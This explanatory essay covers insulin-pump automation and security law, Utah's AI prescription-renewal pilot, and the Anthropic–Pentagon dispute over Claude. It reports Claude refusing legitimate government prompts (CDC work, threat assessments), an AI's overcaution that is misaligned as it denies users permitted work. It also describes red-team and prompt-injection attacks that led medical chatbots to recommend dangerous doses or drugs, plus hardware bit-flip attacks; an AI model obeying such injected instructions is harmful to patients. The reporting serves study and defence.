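Every five minutes, a small computer running OpenAPS reads a glucose sensor, predicts the patient's future glucose level and adjusts the pump. If it predicts 200 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 45, she needs two more units to close the gap of 90. Instead of giving them all at once, the program can raise the pump's flow for the next half hour. If her glucose has fallen by the next reading, perhaps because she walked home, it can cancel the rest.

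Each change OpenAPS makes to the insulin flow expires after about half an hour, so if the computer breaks or loses its connection, the pump goes back to the steady rate the patient and her doctor set.

Before the modification, Boss had not had a good night's sleep in ten years. An alarm would wake him when his glucose was too high or too low, and he would work out a dose while half asleep. He knew about the security flaw, but thought he was much more likely to drink a coffee and forget to enter it than to meet an attacker who knew his pump's serial number. Nextgov reports that Medtronic strongly discouraged such modifications and said they could put patients at risk.

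Boss was right to compare the pump with what he would otherwise have done, which included his own mistakes. But the frequencies alone do not settle the matter, because forgetting a coffee raises his blood sugar for a few hours, whereas an attacker could kill him. He also left out the risk of faults in the home-made system. In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after one patient's unapproved set-up gave repeated wrong doses and caused an overdose that needed medical treatment. No hacker was involved, but the overdose was the kind of injury that people feared from hackers.

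Boss relied on the pump himself, so he was not an outsider, but the flaw that gave his program access would have given a stranger's program access too. Any repair that simply blocked unauthorised senders would therefore have blocked him as well. Some users of these systems suspected that the recall was meant to shut them out. In comments collected by the news site of Sophos, a security company, they complained that clinics would now have to return old pumps instead of passing them on to patients.

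### What trials of automated dosing found

In 2019 Nextgov described the evidence for home-made systems as "one small study and many, many anecdotes". Randomised trials have since provided much better evidence. Their main measure is usually time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested a commercial system on people aged 14 and over, assigning 112 to automated dosing and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor without automated dosing. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) made a similar comparison using the OpenAPS algorithm on a phone, in adults and in children as young as seven. Lewis was one of the researchers. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*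 (Kudva et al., 2025) studied adults with type 2 diabetes, the more common form. The comparison group continued taking insulin as usual and added a glucose sensor.

| Trial | People | Length | Time in range, automated | Time in range, comparison | People with severe lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 168 | 6 months | 61% to 71% | 59% throughout | None |
| Burnside and colleagues | 97 | 24 weeks | 61.2% to 71.2% | 57.7% to 54.5% | None |
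| Kudva and colleagues | 319 | 13 weeks | 48% to 64% | 51% to 52% | One, with automated dosing |

Adjusted for the groups' starting levels, the gain was 11 percentage points in the first trial and 14 points (about three hours and 20 minutes a day) in each of the others. Participants knew which treatment they were getting, and trial volunteers receive more help than most patients do. Still, the results were consistent across different systems and both types of diabetes, and the sensor readings do not depend on anyone's opinion.

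The trials provide much less evidence about severe lows, in which a patient needs somebody else's help. Patients in the automated groups of the two type 1 trials had none in about 76 patient-years of use. That is compatible with a true rate as high as four per 100 patients a year, and the comparison groups had none either. Automated dosing did reduce milder lows slightly in the 2019 trial, cutting the time below 70 by about 13 minutes a day. One patient in that trial's automated group developed ketoacidosis after the set that carries insulin into the body failed.

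Burnside and colleagues' trial supports the patients' view of the algorithm. The researchers ran it on a newer pump that accepted commands from a phone, so the trial does not show that patients needed a flawed pump. However, two participants dropped out because of connection problems. In January 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Loop submitted by the non-profit Tidepool, which gave an official route to software that had started as a way round Medtronic's design.

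Automation also gives an attacker a new target. With a manual pump, a false glucose reading changes the dose only if the patient believes it. An automated system can act on the reading directly, as MCAS did with its faulty sensor. An attacker might therefore use deceptive input, sending the pump false readings instead of breaking into it.

### Benefit against risk

US law requires a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" for medical devices. Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate instructions and warnings. It is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. The company must support both claims with valid scientific evidence.

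Safety in this sense depends on the patient. The same pacemaker is safe for someone whose heart keeps pausing but unsafe for someone with a healthy heart, who would face surgery and a risk of infection with no benefit. Regulators likewise approve an automated pump for particular patients and a particular drug, so it is a much narrower case than AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor.

Many devices reach the market by an easier route, known as 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A product can fail this comparison because of weak security. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to stop a recently discovered threat. If the company could not supply adequate test data, the agency would probably not find the software equivalent, because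 nurses depend on accurate alarms.

Weighing benefit against risk is harder when the risk is an attack. The trials measured the benefit of automated dosing to within a few percentage points, and St. Jude could calculate the rate of failed updates to three decimal places. For attacks, the FDA, like the car standard, asks companies to judge how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead of estimating how often that will happen. Companies can assume the worst case or justify a milder assumption.

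### What Section 524B adds

Congress added Section 524B to the main US law on drugs and medical devices in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", meaning devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a Bluetooth radio or a USB port as the ability to connect, even if the maker never intended the device to go online.

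A company applying to sell such a device must now submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale. It must provide patches on a regular schedule, and sooner for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also list the device's software components, including those from other suppliers, so that hospitals can tell which of their machines contain a widely used component when it turns out to have a flaw.

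The FDA's nonbinding February 2026 guidance explains how to meet these duties. It starts from the premise that "no device is, or can be, completely secure". It recommends that companies assess security separately from ordinary safety and assume that an adversary controls the hospital's network. They should also design devices so that breaking into one does not reveal the keys to others, which would help prevent a single intrusion from becoming a common-cause failure.

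Some of the advice seems to address weaknesses in the old pumps. Serial numbers should not serve as keys, since patients may disclose them. Where an unauthenticated command could do harm, the device should also require a physical action, such as pressing a switch. That would stop a distant intruder who had stolen a key. Requiring a button press every five minutes all night would ruin automated dosing, but a pump could require one only before an unusually large dose.

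The guidance is less helpful to people like Boss. It recommends that someone who steals a patient's login should not be able to change doses reserved for the doctor, but this restriction also stops the patient from changing them. The FDA says that security controls should not be intended to keep users from their own data, but being able to read glucose values does not let a patient control the pump.

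Section 524B also strengthens provider control, because a company that must deliver patches needs a way to alter devices it has already sold. Under the guidance, updates should carry cryptographic signatures. As with cars, these signatures block software from third parties but not a harmful update from the company itself.

The law applies when a company submits a new device or a modification that needs review, so it does not by itself cover older devices, such as a pacemaker implanted in 2015. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) describes research by Marie Moe, who has a pacemaker herself, and two colleagues. They found that a Biotronik pacemaker, the Evia DR-T, did not check who was changing its settings or software, and they demonstrated some attacks from close range.

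### Whether anyone has been harmed

No patient is publicly known to have been injured or killed by a malicious takeover of a pacemaker, defibrillator or insulin pump. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviewed all 18 security warnings the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. Seventeen concerned flaws rated high severity, but the agency had no reports of injuries or deaths.

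In 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted hospitals and medical devices in several countries, and in 2020 a ransomware attack on a German hospital forced ambulances to go elsewhere. One diverted patient died, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her. The danger in her case came from the loss of the hospital's computers when she needed treatment, not from anyone taking over a device in her body.

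Implants and pumps probably have a clean record partly because most of the demonstrated attacks require someone near the patient, and a person that close who wants to kill the patient has easier methods. This protection is weaker when devices connect through phones and company servers, because one intruder might then reach many patients from far away.

As with cars, a successful attack might also go unrecognised. In 2020 the FDA warned that an attack on certain GE patient monitors could pass for normal network traffic. An attack on an insulin pump would be even easier to miss. People with type 1 diabetes already sometimes die of low blood sugar overnight, and a doctor who found an unexplained dose in the pump's history would probably suspect a mistake by the patient. The 2026 guidance recommends that devices log security events and, where appropriate, preserve forensic evidence, but many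 older pumps and implants were not built to do so.

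## AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic would judge whether patients should keep taking any of about 190 drugs, eventually without a doctor approving each decision. An automated insulin pump, by comparison, adjusts one drug that a doctor has already chosen. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reported that no doctor reviewed the renewals, but the state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says a licensed practitioner had to authorise every one. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says this was still the rule in October.

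### How a renewal proceeds

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the renewal procedure. A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph, then looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.

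Otherwise the chatbot interviews her. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it works and whether it has side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a Doctronic doctor licensed in Utah, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

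The drug list covers common long-term treatments, including asthma inhalers, contraceptives, and tablets for blood pressure, depression and diabetes. It excludes injections and controlled substances such as opioids. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but two drugs on it seem to need this. Doctors normally use blood tests to set the dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the memorandum says kidney tests are relevant for metformin, a diabetes drug.

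The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review renewals before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review them afterwards. After that, they review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If the doctors found no dangerous error among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, because

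(1 − 0.012)<sup>250</sup> ≈ 0.05,

so a system that bad would get through the first phase unblemished about one time in 20. A clean record over all 1,250 patients would lower the limit to about one in 400. Later sampling is weaker still. If the system issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a random 5 per cent sample would miss all ten in about 60 per cent of months.

### What Utah waived

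Prescribing without a licence is normally unlawful in Utah, but the state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for renewals that follow the contract. It also excused the system from some duties of telehealth providers, including giving each patient a medical record. The agreement protects doctors from professional discipline for being named as the prescriber when they rely on the AI and never deal with the patient. Privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply, and an injured patient can still sue.

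Either the state or the company can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason. A patient who had stopped seeing her regular doctor would then need another way to get her tablets. Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, which would give her some time to find a doctor.

The federal position is less clear. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's system does, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard their system as practising medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. According to Becker's, the FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene,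 according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So the FDA has not weighed this system's benefits against its risks, as it does for an insulin pump. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might keep deferring to the states or later require authorisation.

### What agreement with doctors can show

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The system's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. The two figures can differ this much because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. For example, a doctor may recommend rest and fluids for either a cold or flu. In the cases where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the system's performance better than the doctor's 36.1 per cent of the time.

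Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. Its results are encouraging for urgent care, but the pilot involves deciding whether a patient who has taken a drug for years should continue. That may depend on a slow decline in kidney function that the patient can't feel and so can't report.

The study also provides no evidence about deliberate manipulation, because its patients wanted treatment and had no obvious reason to deceive the software. If the system mishandled one message in a million, the chance of finding such a message among 500 ordinary ones would be about 0.05 per cent, so the study would almost certainly miss the fault. An attacker could search for that message and send it every time, making the system fail on nearly every attempt, even if the agreement rate for everyone else stayed at 99.2 per cent.

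TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results on renewals after five months of the pilot as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 |

In the 87 cases, the doctor thought the system was too cautious. Excess caution wastes time but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The 65 cases matter more because the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. Without prior review, those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Doctronic rated the risk in its reported disagreements as minor to moderate at worst, and the state knew of no serious safety incident.

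Some disagreement is normal among doctors too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another. This is a fair comparison of agreement rates, but it doesn't show how often the doctors and the system were both wrong.

### Access, cost and the doctors' objections

Supporters argue that without AI, prescriptions would often not be renewed at all. The state's memorandum cites estimates linking failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, a Reason magazine article that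 supports the pilot, warns that requiring FDA approval could delay such tools for years and cost millions of dollars.

The pilot could prevent at most some of the 125,000 deaths. People also miss doses because they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug, and quicker renewal does little about forgetting or side effects. The state doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefit because it put off measuring most outcomes until later phases. It has heard from users and pharmacists who like the convenience, the constant availability and the choice of languages.

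A stronger argument is that ordinary renewals are not very thorough either. The memorandum describes clinics where a covering doctor works through queued requests with limited review of each patient, and telehealth companies that renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. It also concedes that a full medical history matters most for long-term illnesses. It therefore recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

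On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. They warned that patients who keep renewing without that judgement could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

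The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that other medical specialists had examined the plan before launch. The first point was a good answer to the claim of immediate danger, but it did not address the later phases that made the pilot unusual.

Liability was another objection. Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, held the system to a doctor's standard. But in its terms of service, the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May memorandum, the state proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the drug list, and adding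 doctor visits and questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners. The state's slides list changes to the terms that clarify liability. According to the slides, one drug has also been removed, but they don't name it.

In a commentary that TechTarget summarises, Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warned that a company may change its system considerably after a customer has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update its system regularly and use clinical outcomes to train it further. The version that doctors check in the first phase may therefore differ from the one that later renews prescriptions without them.

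Utah nevertheless announced three more pilots with other companies on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI's pilot also covers renewals, while Nolla Health's lets AI prescribe certain acne treatments for the first time. In both, clinicians review the decisions at first. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also signed agreements with two large health systems and plans to use outside evaluators.

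### The attempt to trick Doctronic

Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, had already found weaknesses in the Doctronic AI behind the Utah service. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), Mindgard's researchers got it to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and spread vaccine conspiracy theories, partly by giving it false news of regulatory changes. Mindgard said it had alerted Doctronic in January and that the flaws were still there in March.

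A summary of the article *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* quotes a reply, apparently from Doctronic, saying that the company takes security research seriously, welcomes responsible disclosure and tests its own system against attacks.

Nobody received OxyContin as a result of the experiment. The drug is not on the pilot's list, the state says that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances, and a doctor would have had to approve the order. These limits don't depend on the chatbot's judgement, so they work even when it is completely fooled. They help less with drugs on the list, such as the blood thinner apixaban. A system manipulated into ignoring signs of bleeding could renew apixaban for someone who should stop taking it.

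The state concluded that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That may well be right, but someone attacking the system is not a typical user. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that when the pilot became public in January, critics worried that patients with addictions might manipulate the system to get drugs. Those patients would be deceiving the software to get pills for themselves. To harm another patient, an outsider would have to get false information into that patient's conversation, for instance through a corrupted record or a document that the system consults for everyone.

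### False instructions and altered hardware

Lee and colleagues tested attacks of this second kind in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open in December 2025. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, and injected instructions into half of the conversations. The attack produced the harmful recommendation in 102 of these 108 conversations, and the effect lasted into a later exchange in 75. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide in pregnancy, it worked 33 times out of 36.

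The team also ran five conversations with each of three larger models. The attack succeeded in all five with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five conversations are too few to rank the models, and newer models have since replaced them. The simulations also lacked the drug list, database check and human review that Doctronic uses with its chatbot. Still, the results suggest that a company should not rely on the model itself to detect interference.

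The company that builds a medical chatbot can give it instructions that patients can't see. *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities* tested five models with malicious instructions to answer health questions falsely in an authoritative, scientific tone. The researchers asked each model ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. Four models complied every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in eight of its 20 answers.

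Those models date from 2024, and resistance still varies. Modi (2026) tested six consumer chatbots with requests for health disinformation and found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted all of them, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini often did not. But those requests came from ordinary users, and a chatbot that refuses them might still follow the same instructions from the company that deploys it.

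Someone could also alter the machine that runs the model without changing the model's instructions. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), published by CNN in October, covers new research into attacks on the hardware beneath major AI models that could make chatbots give users faulty and dangerous answers. A model consists largely of stored numbers, so changing those numbers in a chip's memory changes the model's behaviour even if the original software file is intact.

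An earlier paper, *GPUHammer* (2025) by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, showed that altering a single bit in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent. People would soon notice a medical service that failed so badly. Plausible but dangerous advice, as described in the CNN report, would be much harder to spot. Utah's contract requires Doctronic to verify the integrity of its software and firmware. That should expose an altered file, but might not expose a number that changed in memory after the check. Error-correcting memory offers some protection against the attack in *GPUHammer*, but reduces speed.

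### Whether a doctor is a good check

Utah's main safeguard against all of this is the reviewing doctor, so it matters how well doctors catch a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

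| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Only five radiologists were in that group, and all the participants knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than one would expect from a product in use, which could have made participants more suspicious than usual or tired them out.

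A later randomised trial found a similar effect with a language model. In a preprint, Qazi and colleagues (2025) describe giving 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that training in AI is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice.

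Good software can help enough to outweigh this problem. MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, compared AI-supported mammography screening with standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings (Hernström et al., 2025). However, nobody was trying to mislead the software, and Dratsch's experiment is closer to what would happen if somebody did.

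People do not always defer to a machine. Child-protection workers in one American county often corrected wrong risk scores, and Utah's reviewers questioned 9 per cent of the system's proposed renewals. But the 91 per cent agreement rate would be high whether the system was nearly always right or busy doctors tended to accept what it proposed. The state could test which explanation is right by having some doctors decide before they see the recommendation, or by slipping in a few renewals known to be wrong.

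Another disadvantage for the reviewing doctors is that, according to TechTarget, they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but if the chatbot fails to ask about a new rash or leaves it out of its notes, the doctor doesn't know about it and misses the same problem as the software. Phoning the patient would give the doctor an independent source, but would use up much of the time the pilot is meant to save.

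### When doctors lose practice

Doctors who work with AI long enough may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

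Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the study was observational, without random assignment of patients to the earlier or later period, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the software to highlight something, a habit that could fade after a while without it.

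If the effect is real, a hospital whose AI fails or comes under suspicion would have to fall back on doctors who are out of practice. Renewing a prescription is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, and nobody has shown a similar decline in it. Still, a doctor who reviews 5 per cent of renewals gets much less practice than one who decides them all.

Younger doctors may never learn to judge a renewal without AI. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, one of the two health systems working with Utah, told KPCW that up to 40 per cent of today's providers will have retired by 2035. He gave this as a reason to use AI, but it also means that many of the doctors who did learn the skill will be gone.

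## The dispute over military use of Claude

Doctronic asked Utah to let its AI make more decisions by itself, whereas Anthropic refused to allow the US military two uses of its model Claude. In March 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It said it feared that Anthropic might override the military's use of Claude by disabling or altering the model during an operation. Two courts have since ruled on whether the department could lawfully act on that fear, reaching different results under different statutes.

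### Two limits and a demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy for the department allowed uses such as foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

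These limits did not seem to trouble the department at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

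Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave. Hegseth answered that the president and the public should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should be able to veto its operations.

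In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive apparently questioned Claude's use in one operation, which added to the strain. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative site, says that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that January. The record before Judge Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

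On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

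Hegseth had issued designations under two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that a challenge to a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the February orders before Judge Lin in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March.

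### The department's argument

Michael set out the department's reasoning in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Together with Hegseth's determination, it makes this argument:

1. Soldiers would rely on Claude during operations, so their lives would be in danger if it stopped working or did something unexpected.
2. Anthropic has red lines of its own and might act on them.
3. The company could disable the model or change its behaviour, even in the middle of an operation.
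4. AI models are opaque, so the department might not discover a hidden change in time.
5. Depending on Claude is therefore an unacceptable security risk, and no measure milder than exclusion would reduce it enough.

Michael argued that Anthropic might act on its red lines. He pointed out that it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and said its leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also cited the executive's question about the operation and what he called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

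The argument can hold even if Anthropic bears no ill will. An officer using Claude to sort incoming threats has no time to find out why it declined a request, or to contact Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government, made this case after Judge Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

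The department's account of how Anthropic could interfere changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers then told Judge Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They said Anthropic might instead secretly alter a new version before delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical commentary, also reports that the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

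### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic told the courts that it could not do what Michael first feared. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that the company told the D.C. Circuit it could not control how the military uses Claude. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public-sector work, said in a declaration that Anthropic hands the model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further role in deployment. According to the declaration, the company cannot then access, change or shut down the model, or read the department's prompts.

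Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk. According to Ramasamy, Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour. The safeguards on the commercial version can sometimes intervene during use.

He described the usage policy as purely contractual. If the department broke it, Anthropic could not directly detect the violation or stop it by technical means. The company presents its December offer as a way for the department to go beyond the two limits when necessary. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond those limits.

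In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic also accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to a competitor. The company's complaint was that Hegseth had used a law against sabotage to punish a domestic supplier for its contract terms and public statements.

The technical evidence came from Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. The department and its contractors run the systems in question, so they were well placed to contradict that evidence, but the government offered Judge Lin nothing to show that they could.

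### Who can change a deployed model

Answering a prompt does not change a language model's stored numbers, so a copy on the department's machines stays the same until somebody replaces it. In his memo, Michael had worried about "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. That could happen only when a new version replaced the installed one.

Whoever hosts the model therefore has most of the day-to-day control. According to the undisputed evidence, Anthropic does not have the kind of live link to Claude on the department's systems that a driverless-taxi company has to its cars.

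Anthropic could try to sabotage a military operation through an update to Claude, but it can't deploy one alone. Ramasamy said that Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the department test the new model before the department approves it. To sabotage an operation this way, Anthropic would have to prepare the change in advance, get it past the tests and wait for the department to install it. The department could refuse the new version and keep the old one, though it would gradually fall behind users of newer models.

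During training, Anthropic rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the tendency to decline becomes part of the model's weights. These refusals therefore work just as well on a classified network with no outside connection. For example, the model could decline an analyst's request to summarize intercepted calls in which the speakers discuss a killing, without anyone at Anthropic making a decision about that request or learning of it.

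In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says the appeals record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The article is an opinion column and reproduces a quotation that names the wrong judge as the majority's author, so its details may be unreliable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic later resolved the problems the appeals court cited.

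This helps explain why the two courts described Anthropic so differently. Judge Lin accepted that the company could not technically enforce its usage policy. The D.C. Circuit's majority called it "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic cannot enforce its policy on a model it has already delivered but can shape what the next one will refuse. This does not settle how far it trained the two disputed limits into Claude Gov.

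A trained-in refusal is an override only if it defeats the expectation of the person relying on the system. If the department knows that Claude declines a certain task, and has confirmed this in its own tests, the refusal is a known limit of the product, like a lorry's maximum load. If an officer discovers the refusal halfway through an operation, it has much the same effect as switching the model off. Disclosing the limits makes such surprises less likely but can't rule them out, because the model has to judge each request by its wording and may decline something that neither Anthropic nor the department meant to exclude.

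### What the department can verify

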